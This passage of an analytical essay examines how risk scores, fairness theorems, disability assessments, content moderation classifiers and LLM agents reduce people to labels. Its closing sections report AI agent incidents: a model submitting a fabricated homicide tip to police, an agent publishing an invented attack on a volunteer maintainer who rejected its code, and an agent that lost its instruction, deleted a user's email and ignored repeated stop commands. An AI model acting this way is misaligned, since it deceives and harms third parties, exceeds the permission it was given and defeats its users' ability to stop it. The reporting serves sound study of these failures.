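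| By individual worth | 1.00 | 33.3 on average |

An organisation that cares only about applicants' worth but cannot observe it would rank them by group, which excludes all 40 strong applicants from the disadvantaged group. Compared with using the merged score, separating out those 40 raises both the average worth of those admitted and the number admitted from the disadvantaged group, because the 40 are worth 1.0 each and the other 160 applicants average 0.75.

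Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two general versions of this result. They call the average worth of the people admitted *efficiency* and the share who come from the disadvantaged group *equity*. They assume that two applicants with the same full set of features x have the same worth f(x), whatever their group. They also assume a particular pattern of disadvantage:

if f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

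Here μ(x, A) is the fraction of all applicants who have features x and belong to the advantaged group, and μ(x, D) is the same fraction for the disadvantaged group. This assumption means that the better a set of features is, the larger the advantaged group's share of the people who have it. In the example, the ratio is 80 to 40 among strong applicants and 20 to 60 among weak ones. The other assumptions are that every set of features occurs in both groups, that averages never coincide by chance, and that each cell's score is the true average of the people in it.

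A score is simple if each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as a short decision tree does, and at least one cell mixes people of different worth. By the first theorem, every simple score has an alternative that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number.

The second theorem covers any score that ignores group membership and gives the same value to people of different worth. If the organisation splits the people who share each score by group, efficiency rises and equity falls. For example, when a college stops reading application essays, disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose a way to show their ability. If disadvantaged students write fewer good essays on average because their schools are weaker, the college also has a reason to use students' backgrounds to guess how good the unread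 essays are.

The proof of the first theorem mostly works like the example. If a cell contains people from both groups with the same sets of features, those with the best features have a higher value than the cell's average, and some of them are disadvantaged. Moving a few of these people ahead of the cell raises both measures. The proof is harder when the score already separates the groups. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that in this case some advantaged applicant must have a higher score than a disadvantaged applicant with identical features, so there is still an unfairness to correct.

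A band such as "scores from 16 to 20" is not simple in this sense, because it combines people with quite different features. But a more general version of the first theorem also applies to such bands, provided the score does not use group membership.

More detail does not always make decisions fairer. In the example, ranking by individual worth admits 33 disadvantaged applicants on average, compared with 50 under the merged score. Even if the organisation broke every tie in their favour, it would admit only 40. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with their own example. The rule that improves on both measures has to use group membership, because it puts strong disadvantaged applicants ahead of equally strong advantaged ones. Those advantaged applicants might well complain that the organisation was not treating them as individuals. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the rule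 repairs harm caused by the simplification, and that many institutions already take a disadvantaged background into account. In some settings, the law would forbid such a rule.

The theorems undermine the idea that an organisation gains fairness when it gives up accuracy for a simple score, though they do not establish which ranking it should use. They apply to people as well as software. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that a stereotype is the same kind of simplification, since it groups people who differ and treats them alike.

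Public agencies use many scores to assign burdens, and the theorems do not directly apply to burdens. If a county investigated a larger number of disadvantaged families, the model's measure of equity would rise, but the families would be unlikely to see that as an improvement. One could treat being left alone as the rationed benefit, but a child may need an investigation even if the parent dreads it.

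### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

The two theorems also assume that the score estimates the right quantity. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing support and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a proxy for how much care they would need.

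The researchers examined the records of about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at any score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

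This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obstacles to getting care and less trust in doctors probably both contributed. A patient who could not get to a specialist cost less, so the software gave her a lower score and she was less likely to get help. In O'Neill's terms, the score was an idealisation, because it relied on the false assumption that people with equal needs receive equal care.

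More information about the patients would not have solved this problem, because the software would have used it to predict more accurately how little the hospital was going to spend on them. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

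The manufacturer confirmed the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In a version it developed with the researchers, which predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84 percent. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it.

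The correction changed what the software predicted and required no new facts about any patient. Child welfare scores raise a similar question because they often predict removal from home. Officials and courts decide whether to remove a child, and a child may suffer serious harm without being removed.

### What caseworkers do with a score

Staff who have both a score and a description of the family could, in principle, combine the formula's consistency with knowledge of the circumstances. To find out whether they do, Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County decided which of 207 reports to investigate. The county had recorded the meetings during a randomised trial of its tool.

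The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They looked at the family's history, read the new allegation and discussed what to do. Some teams, chosen at random, then looked at the score before making a final decision.

Caseworkers moved on if the score matched their own judgment, and ignored it if it was in the middle of the range. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, but nobody in the transcripts discussed it. A 12 out of 20 looks like a 60 percent chance of removal, when even a 20 meant only 35 percent. Ignoring the middle scores may have done little harm, though, since the chance of removal changed only moderately across that part of the range.

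When a score surprised the caseworkers, they usually explained it away. Often they said, with some justification, that the tool lacked context. It was designed not to use the new report, so it could not account for an injury the child had just suffered. The caseworkers also knew things that were not in the tool's records, such as which callers they could trust, whether a parent was already seeing a counsellor, and whether a child was staying with grandparents for a while. In one case, they thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent, when the child was staying overnight with a step-parent. A team like this might well have taken Maria's help into account.

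Other explanations were wrong. One caseworker said a family's score was low because its only recorded problem was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team became more cautious about dropping the report. Across all 207 reports, the score was not significantly associated with the decision to investigate, but a test on so few reports could have missed a moderate association. The odds of investigation could be up to three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1 and still be within the usual margin of error.

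The study did not follow the children, so it does not show whether the caseworkers were right. The research on broken legs is a reason to doubt that they were. But the score estimated the chance of removal over two years, while the team had to decide whether a particular report needed a visit. One team dropped a report about a boy with a score of 19 because he was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had got home safely from school, though his long-term risk may still have been high.

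These recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the county has updated the tool since. Trials elsewhere suggest that a score can help even when people are free to ignore it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months. Supervisors received the usual case records for every referral, plus a score for a randomly selected group. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or go into foster care, while little changed for children at lower risk. Referrals with a score also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The Colorado caseworkers also paid most attention to extreme scores, so extreme scores may be the most useful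 ones to people who already know the case.

Across a larger area, the effect seems modest. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1 percent. The reductions were concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children, which is evidence against the fear that scores always expose minorities to more intervention. A fall in confirmed cases could mean less maltreatment or just fewer findings of it.

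Decisions made without a score leave plenty of room for improvement. *Better Together?* (2025), an account of another field experiment in child protection, reports that in California from 2014 to 2019, most children whose maltreatment the authorities confirmed for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those reports may have looked minor at the time, but the figure makes it hard to defend the existing system merely because people run it.

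### Disability budgets in Australia

Governments also use standard assessments to decide how much help people get. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) gives people with disabilities individual budgets for support. From April 2027, it will start moving adults to a new method of setting those budgets, and it expects to have moved all participants by December 2030. The assessment measures need rather than risk, but it raises the same difficulty of reducing a person's life to standard categories.

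Under the new method, a trained assessor has a structured conversation with the participant. The Department of Health's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper, lists 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care and communication, divided into 54 topics. The assessor records how often the person needs support and how much. A second questionnaire covers personal circumstances, including living arrangements and help from family. Some people have further assessments for needs such as epilepsy or home modifications.

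The agency that runs the scheme then turns the assessment into a budget. According to the NDIS's *a new way of planning*, staff must do this by applying a method set out in rules to the assessment report. The Department of Health's fact sheet *New framework planning* describes several ways of doing so. For help at home, staff multiply the hours a person needs by an hourly cost. For therapy and support in the community, the assessment mainly places the person at a "relative needs level", and each level corresponds to an amount of funding. People at the same level would therefore start from the same amount, just as families in one band share a risk score, although the rules allow adjustments for things like living in a remote area.

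The government's main argument for the change is consistency. An independent review in 2023 found the existing planning process inconsistent and inequitable. If two planners would give the same person very different budgets, her budget depends partly on which planner she gets rather than on her circumstances. Standard rules can reduce this kind of error, as the research on formulas suggests.

The Department of Health's *NDIS Rules* (2026) summarises 1,518 responses to an earlier consultation. Many people feared that the assessment would not capture their individual circumstances, and some worried about being assessed on a good day. Suppose someone needs two hours of help on most days but ten hours on three days out of ten, an average of 4.4 hours a day. A budget based on that average could work well. It doesn't show when the bad days fall, but participants can largely make up for this by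 spending much of their funding flexibly and saving hours for those days, if they can find a support worker at short notice. A budget based on a good day would falsely assume that every day is like that, and would cover less than half of what the person needs.

Help from relatives could lead to a similar mistake. Some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents feared that the new system would treat cultural obligations to family as an unlimited capacity to provide care. The entry "lives with daughter" on a form does not establish that the daughter is free all day or has agreed to provide care.

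Respondents also asked whether algorithms would replace human decisions. Under the plans, the assessor goes over the information with the participant, and a second official checks that the report is complete and later reviews the budget. That official can correct an unsuitable budget only if the rules allow it. The detailed calculations were still being tested when the department published its paper in August 2026. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, objected that nobody had yet tested the assessment tool's validity with autistic people and that the government had released very little about how it would calculate the total.

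Plans under the new method can last up to five years, so an error in the assessment could affect someone for a long time. Under a law passed in August, participants can request an early reassessment if they have a significant and ongoing change in their needs or in their living, work or family support arrangements (NDIS, 2026). The agency then has 90 days to decide whether to carry one out. Someone who was assessed on a good day has had no such change and would need a replacement assessment instead. In October, the department was still asking the public when officials should arrange one.

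## Meaning and purpose: posts reduced to labels in content moderation

Social media companies usually decide what to do about a post without asking the person who wrote it what they meant, whereas a disability assessor can ask people what they need.

Moderation, or deciding which posts to allow, usually involves two abstractions. A written policy divides speech into categories, such as threats or hate speech. Software then gives each post a label or a score for a category, and a high enough score can lead the company to remove the post, close the account or report the user to the authorities.

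Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans attacks that use slurs. It defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" on the basis of a characteristic such as race. The policy lets people use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intent is clear. But if the software's only output is the probability that a post is hateful, an insult and an affectionate greeting can get the same score, in which case the exception has no effect.

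Each violation may also add a strike to the user's account, and Meta closes accounts that reach a set number of strikes. It closes an account after a single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, according to *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

### Known images and new ones

Software can find illegal images by matching or by classification. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, converts known images of child abuse into digital codes and checks whether a new upload has a matching code, even if someone has slightly altered the picture. Someone has already judged the original, so a match is strong evidence of what the upload shows. In 2018, Google developed a classifier that estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. The classifier can lead the police to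 children they do not yet know about, but it can also flag innocent pictures that resemble abuse.

Neither method represents why someone has an image. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material. Google labelled the material correctly and suspended his accounts, though his purpose was innocent. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he could not get into his accounts for months.

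### What a label leaves out

In such cases, the labels leave out communicative intent, meaning what a speaker is trying to do with a message and how the speaker relates to the audience. This is much broader than intent in the pedestrian case, which meant only a predicted goal.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send it to a 13-year-old as a step towards abuse, or the child's older sibling might send it about a surprise present. To distinguish the two, software would need information about who sent the message and what the earlier ones said.

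In other cases, the purpose is clear from the post itself. A person can use a slur to insult someone, mention it to explain its history, quote it to condemn it, or reclaim it as a term of pride. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies the philosophical distinction between using and mentioning words to counterspeech, or replies that challenge hate. These replies often repeat the words they condemn. If software flags a reply whose text makes its purpose clear, the software has either discarded the distinction or failed to act on it.

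### Dialect and toxicity scores in 2019

Early research found that some classifiers responded strongly to dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran pairs of phrases through Perspective, a Google tool that scored text for toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent. An equivalent in African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 95 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand it as harmless.

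The team also trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. It wrongly labelled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in English associated with white speakers. Its overall accuracy was still higher on the African American English tweets, at 94.3 percent against 87.5, probably because crowdworkers had labelled most of them "offensive" and the classifier could do well by predicting that label.

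Some of the bias therefore came from the people who supplied the labels. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked one group of workers to consider a tweet's dialect and another to consider its author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers given neither prompt answered "yes" 42.5 percent of the time. The figure fell to 33.1 percent with the dialect prompt and 30.1 percent with the race prompt. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, a short prompt about dialect or race changed how workers judged the same tweets, and a classifier trained on labels made without such prompts cannot learn that difference.

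### HateCheck's paired cases

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests that separate the meaning of a post from its vocabulary. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short texts for the tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, and eleven contain harmless ones with similar wording, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants".

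Perspective passed 98 percent of harmless sentences with swear words, but only 28.4 percent of those with reclaimed slurs and 15.6 percent of those that quoted hate to denounce it. A rival product, SiftNinja, passed 79.8 percent of the denouncements. But it also missed more than 90 percent of the statements that openly expressed hatred of a group, so it did well on the denouncements mainly because it flagged very little.

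HateCheck leaves out cases that depend on information outside the text, such as an earlier message or the speaker's identity. It can therefore test whether software classifies a quotation correctly, but it could not include the message about keeping chats secret.

### Which errors have shrunk

Large language models did not immediately solve the problem with quotations. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck with several definitions of hate speech, and all three wrongly flagged most denouncements. Newer models do far better. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song) tested four models cheap enough to label text in bulk. Each scored at least 95 percent in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones.

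| Model | Year of study | Denouncements of hate wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 2020 | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 | 2025 | 93.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 2025 | 84.8% |
| Mistral | 2025 | 76.6% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2026 | 15.6% |

MiniMax had the lowest overall score of the four, but it still classified 146 of the 173 denouncements correctly, compared with 27 for Perspective. HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may be in the newer models' training data, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

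Some of the remaining errors have causes other than missing information. MiniMax's explanations sometimes correctly identified a hateful phrase as a quotation, but the model flagged the text anyway. Reclaimed slurs also remained a problem, accounting for 8 of the 13 harmless statements about Black people that another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged.

Models also missed some hate speech because they treated it as personal dislike. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It classed "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but treated the same sentence about women as dislike of one person. The gap was still 6.7 points when the model was given a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, and the decrease could be due to chance.

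The same definition covered national origin but did not mention immigrants. With the definition in its instructions, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. An omission in a written policy can thus change the labels even when the software can recognise the hate.

### Which errors remain

HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial, and real posts are harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur judged each post, and the study compared their judgments with the output of eight systems built on language models, including GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, both now fairly old. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement,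 the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly all scored below zero.

About 59 percent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only when their instructions included definitions. WildGuard, designed for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

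Some of this disagreement may reflect missing facts. The researchers asked the annotators to suppose that the post's author belonged to the group, but a platform often does not know whether that is true. Better instructions helped some systems, but not always by making them better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory uses. The system became more lenient towards both, which increased the risk of missing real insults.

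Commercial services make errors in both directions too. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them with about five million queries. On a set of texts where much of the hate was implicit, Perspective flagged only 1.2 percent of harmless texts but missed 75.4 percent of hateful ones. Google's text moderation service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, though only 200 were.

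Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, found that results also depend on language. They tested five open systems in eleven languages. One was a version of Qwen3Guard, which its developers built to screen requests to chatbots, not for this task. In English, it wrongly flagged 26 percent of the harmless cases and missed 9 percent of the implicit hate. In Hindi written in Latin letters, it wrongly flagged 20 percent and missed 77 percent. A company that looked only at wrongful flags would conclude that the system treated Hindi speakers better than English speakers, even though it mostly failed to protect them from implicit hate.

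### Photographs for a doctor

On a Friday night in February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful, and he took photographs to track the problem. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) calls him Mark. His wife arranged a video appointment for the next morning, and a nurse asked for photos for the doctor to review beforehand. Mark's wife texted some close-ups from his phone to her own and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system.

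Mark's phone also backed up his photographs to Google, whose classifier flagged them. A human moderator would then have checked that they met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account two days after he took the pictures. It also reported the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as American law requires when a company finds such material.

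Mark lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google provided his phone service. Without the number, he could not receive the security codes for his other accounts. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason.

The police meanwhile obtained a warrant for everything in his Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked, and Mark learned of the investigation only from a letter in December. Mark appealed to Google again with the police report, but Google still refused.

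Almost the same thing happened to a father in Houston, whom the newspaper calls Cassio, after he photographed his son at a paediatrician's request. A detective cleared him soon after seeing his messages with the paediatrician, but Cassio did not get his account back either.

The reporter had seen Mark's photographs and thought the decision to flag them was understandable. The photographs were innocent because of why Mark took them and whom they were for, but neither fact was visible in the images. A human moderator who sees only the image has the same information as the classifier, so adding such a moderator does little to prevent this mistake.

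Google told the newspaper that it had consulted paediatricians about conditions that might appear in medical photographs, and that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in Mark's photographs. The reviewers had also found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. EFF, a digital rights organisation, reports that Google employees looked through his entire collection of family and friend photographs. They had far more data about Mark as a result, but seem to have judged both the video and the photographs by what they showed.

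By the second appeal, Google had both Mark's explanation and the result of the police investigation, but it did not act on this context. It could have kept the account locked until the investigation ended and then restored it. A report to the authorities can lead someone to find out why a picture exists, but Google's decision to close the account did not depend on what the investigation found.

### Wrongful bans in 2025

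In 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly closed their accounts, often over alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta did not tell one of them, a 21-year-old woman in Texas, which post had broken the rules. She wondered whether it was a picture of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

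A former teacher in London lost his Instagram account in May and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram apologised, said he had done nothing wrong and restored the account. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case.

These reports do not show how often Meta gets such decisions wrong. The people who contacted the BBC had chosen to complain, and some may have broken the rules. Meta acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. It also said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. An error rate of 1 percent would mean 6,350 of those removals were mistakes.

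Meta also widened the grounds for a ban that July. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, reports that Meta can now disable users' accounts for liking or saving child abuse content, where the earlier rules mentioned only restrictions on certain features. A like reveals even less about a person's purpose than a post does. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board claimed that Meta had banned them for interacting with content it had allowed on its platforms.

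### A decision that turned on context

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) deals with five posts that Meta had removed under its hate speech rules. In a Greek video, a drag queen used a slur for gay men to describe their own walk and clothes. An Indian video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur. The slur targets Dalits, many of whom now use it with pride. In a comment from Ecuador, a user affectionately called a friend "cholo", a word that people have also used to demean indigenous and mixed-race people.

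Meta's written policy already allowed all five posts, only one of which was in English, and the company restored them once the board raised the cases. The board overturned the removals because of who was speaking and why. It saw the cases as evidence of a continuing problem with the exception, having found a similar error in a 2021 Instagram post about derogatory Arabic words.

In its decision on the Arabic words, the Oversight Board noted a concern that some audiences may hear a slur whatever the speaker intends. A policy can reasonably consider both the speaker's purpose and the audience's reaction, but a single hatefulness score does not distinguish a post that attacks someone from one that merely contains a word some readers find painful.

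### Volume, missed abuse and appeals

Companies reply, correctly, that they have too many posts for people to read. The work is also bad for the people who do it. Hartmann and colleagues note that outsourced moderators see distressing material and may earn as little as $1.80 an hour.

But volume is a better argument for automatic screening than for automatic punishment. Suppose people upload ten million photographs, ten of which show abuse. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest would flag about 109 photographs, about 100 of them innocent. Nobody could review ten million photographs by hand, but a company could hear from the users who uploaded the flagged ones before making a ban permanent. Asking them too early might warn an abuser to destroy evidence. But Google had already alerted Mark by disabling his account, so listening to his explanation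 would not have revealed anything more to him.

A company could also make fewer wrongful accusations by acting only on higher scores, but it would then miss more abuse, and a new image may be the only sign that a child needs help. In 2021, the American reporting centre alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. Mark's and Cassio's sons were wrongly among them, but two known mistakes don't justify abandoning a system that may have found many real victims.

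Missing context can also leave people in danger. In the account ban that the Oversight Board reviewed, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either picture promptly. It acted only after she complained to employees she knew, and the board agreed with its decision to close the account. She told the board that the user had also stalked her offline, which would make the pictures more alarming than they might look on their own.

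Appeals could restore some of the missing context, but only if users know what they are accused of and reviewers can act on their response. The people the BBC interviewed did not know which post had caused the ban. Meta now lets some users add an explanation to an appeal, but when it last reported on this, it was still considering whether to prioritize human review of appeals that rely on an exception. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* calls for detailed reasons, disclosure of any automation and a chance to appeal in writing.

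An abuser can also claim that a photograph was for a doctor, so reviewers need evidence they can check. A message from a clinic would often be enough. Similarly, a hospital record is a better reason than a general impression to overrule a risk score.

Sabadin and colleagues point out that software that uses more context also exposes more private conversation to analysis. An appeal can be less intrusive because users can choose what to reveal. Cassio cleared his name by showing a detective his messages with the paediatrician, whereas the warrant in Mark's case covered everything in his account.

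## Consent and standing: third parties in the records of LLM agents

An LLM agent can work from the full text of messages like Cassio's, so it might seem to lose less about people than a grid or a score does. People who doubt this often blame tokenisation, the first step in processing the text, usually mistakenly.

### Splitting text into tokens

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are common strings of characters, and replaces each token with a number. "Maria" might be one token and "physiotherapy" three. This sounds like a drastic way to represent a person, but most current tokenisers work from the bytes in which a computer stores the text, so software can reverse the process exactly:

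decode(encode(text)) = text

Tokenisation that can be reversed exactly causes no aliasing, because if two different texts had the same tokens, decoding could return only one of them. An exception is the "uncased" version of BERT, which Google released in 2018. It put all text into lower case, so the name Rose had the same token as the flower. Tokens also make some tasks awkward, such as counting the letters in a word.

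The model's later calculations can also preserve the text. In 2025 Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a standard language model almost always gives different texts different internal states. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same state. But different states can still lead to the same action.

Models can also work out facts that nobody wrote down. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as where they lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. If an agent with this ability ignores someone's circumstances, it may well have the information but not be using it.

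Even so, agents lose information about people. Some facts never reach the text, and a form or summary can drop others, as happened at the clinic with Maria's request that nobody phone her daughter.

### Being owed something

That request is about more than Maria's wellbeing. A person has standing if the agent owes them something, which means it can wrong them and may have to ask them before it acts. They don't have to be the agent's user. Maria's daughter has never used the clinic's system, but it can still phone her, describe her or promise her help.

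Someone can be wronged without being worse off. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who enters your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing and leaves no trace. He still wrongs you, because he had no right to use your bed without asking.

Suppose the clinic's agent phones Maria's daughter, who happily agrees to drive her to the appointment. The outcome is the same whether Maria had allowed the call or had asked the clinic not to make it. An agent that represented only how well things turned out would treat the two cases alike. To respect her decision, it needs a record of what she agreed to:

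the agent may do a to x at time t only if x agreed to a before t and has not withdrawn

The consent requirement is a safety property because an agent violates it at the moment it acts without consent. Maria might forgive the call later, but she still would not have agreed to it. The requirement also depends on whose agreement is on record. Maria can let the clinic use her own medical notes, but she cannot commit her daughter's time on Thursday morning.

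A utilitarian might reply that consent matters only because people usually suffer when others ignore it. On that view, Ripstein's stranger did something wrong because he might have been caught, or because a world full of such strangers would be frightening. This disagreement makes little difference to how an agent should behave now, because an agent that cannot reliably predict how a phone call will affect a family has good reason under either theory to ask for consent.

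Having standing does not always give a person a veto. Maria may mention her daughter in an email without asking her, and a journalist may criticise a minister against the minister's wishes. In such cases the agent may owe the third party honesty or confidentiality rather than a request for permission.

### A false tip about a real murder

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved killing. The model was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for random web pages and then performed them. One of the pages described the case and had a form for information from the public.

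Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report at length. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

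The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the incident among several cases that had "minimal real-world impact".

That is probably a fair description of the harm, but the police objected largely to an AI system presenting an invention as if it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide. They pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. A detective is entitled not to be lied to about a death, even if a spam filter catches the lie. Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, so for more than two months nobody could tell the people concerned.

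The model's context included the murder and the purpose of the form. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content for its task, without trying to mislead anyone, but adds that its view may change. If that explanation is right, the model treated a working form as a sample and acted as though nobody would receive what it wrote.

The police also had a limited representation of the sender, because the name field on an anonymous form is blank whether it comes from a frightened witness or a computer program. Without the spam filter, detectives would have had little to go on except the text, which was vague but sounded human.

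### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an LLM agent on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh describes what followed in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

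The project requires a human who understands each proposed change, and Shambaugh rejected this one under that rule. The agent then went through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In his first account, which AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh adds that the post ignored relevant context and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised.

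The agent's operator came forward anonymously, described the agent as a "social experiment", and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. Most of their messages to the agent were a few words long, and when it reported a comment or mention, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down". Its one overall rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and it permitted everything else.

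Nobody has verified the operator's story. Shambaugh gives 75 percent odds that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

Shambaugh's standing entitled him not to have someone make up facts about him, and the rule against leaking private information did not cover fabrication. His standing did not give him a right to approve what others publish about him, and anyone may criticise a maintainer's decision. The operator could give up their own chance to review the post, but could not waive the agent's obligations to Shambaugh.

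The agent collected a good deal of information about Shambaugh and used it against him, so poor information about him is an unlikely cause. But it seems to have missed or ignored the reasons for his decision. Shambaugh explains that he had set the task aside for beginners, and that describing it took him longer than making the change would have. An AI agent would gain nothing from doing the task. The maintainers later decided the improvement was not worth including anyway.

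The post then shaped how other people, and possibly other software, would represent him. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. He wondered what would happen if a future employer asked a chatbot to review his application and the chatbot found the accusations.

Within days, the news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written, and admitted that AI had fabricated them. He guesses that a chatbot could not open his blog, which blocks AI programs from copying it, and made up plausible quotations instead. If so, the chatbot replaced missing information about him with false information, which is again idealisation.

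### An instruction that disappeared

The same month, another OpenClaw agent began deleting its own user's email. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation on his blog.

The arrangement had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software replaces the older part of an agent's context with a summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The agent began running commands to delete mail in bulk. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she told it to stop three times from her phone, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

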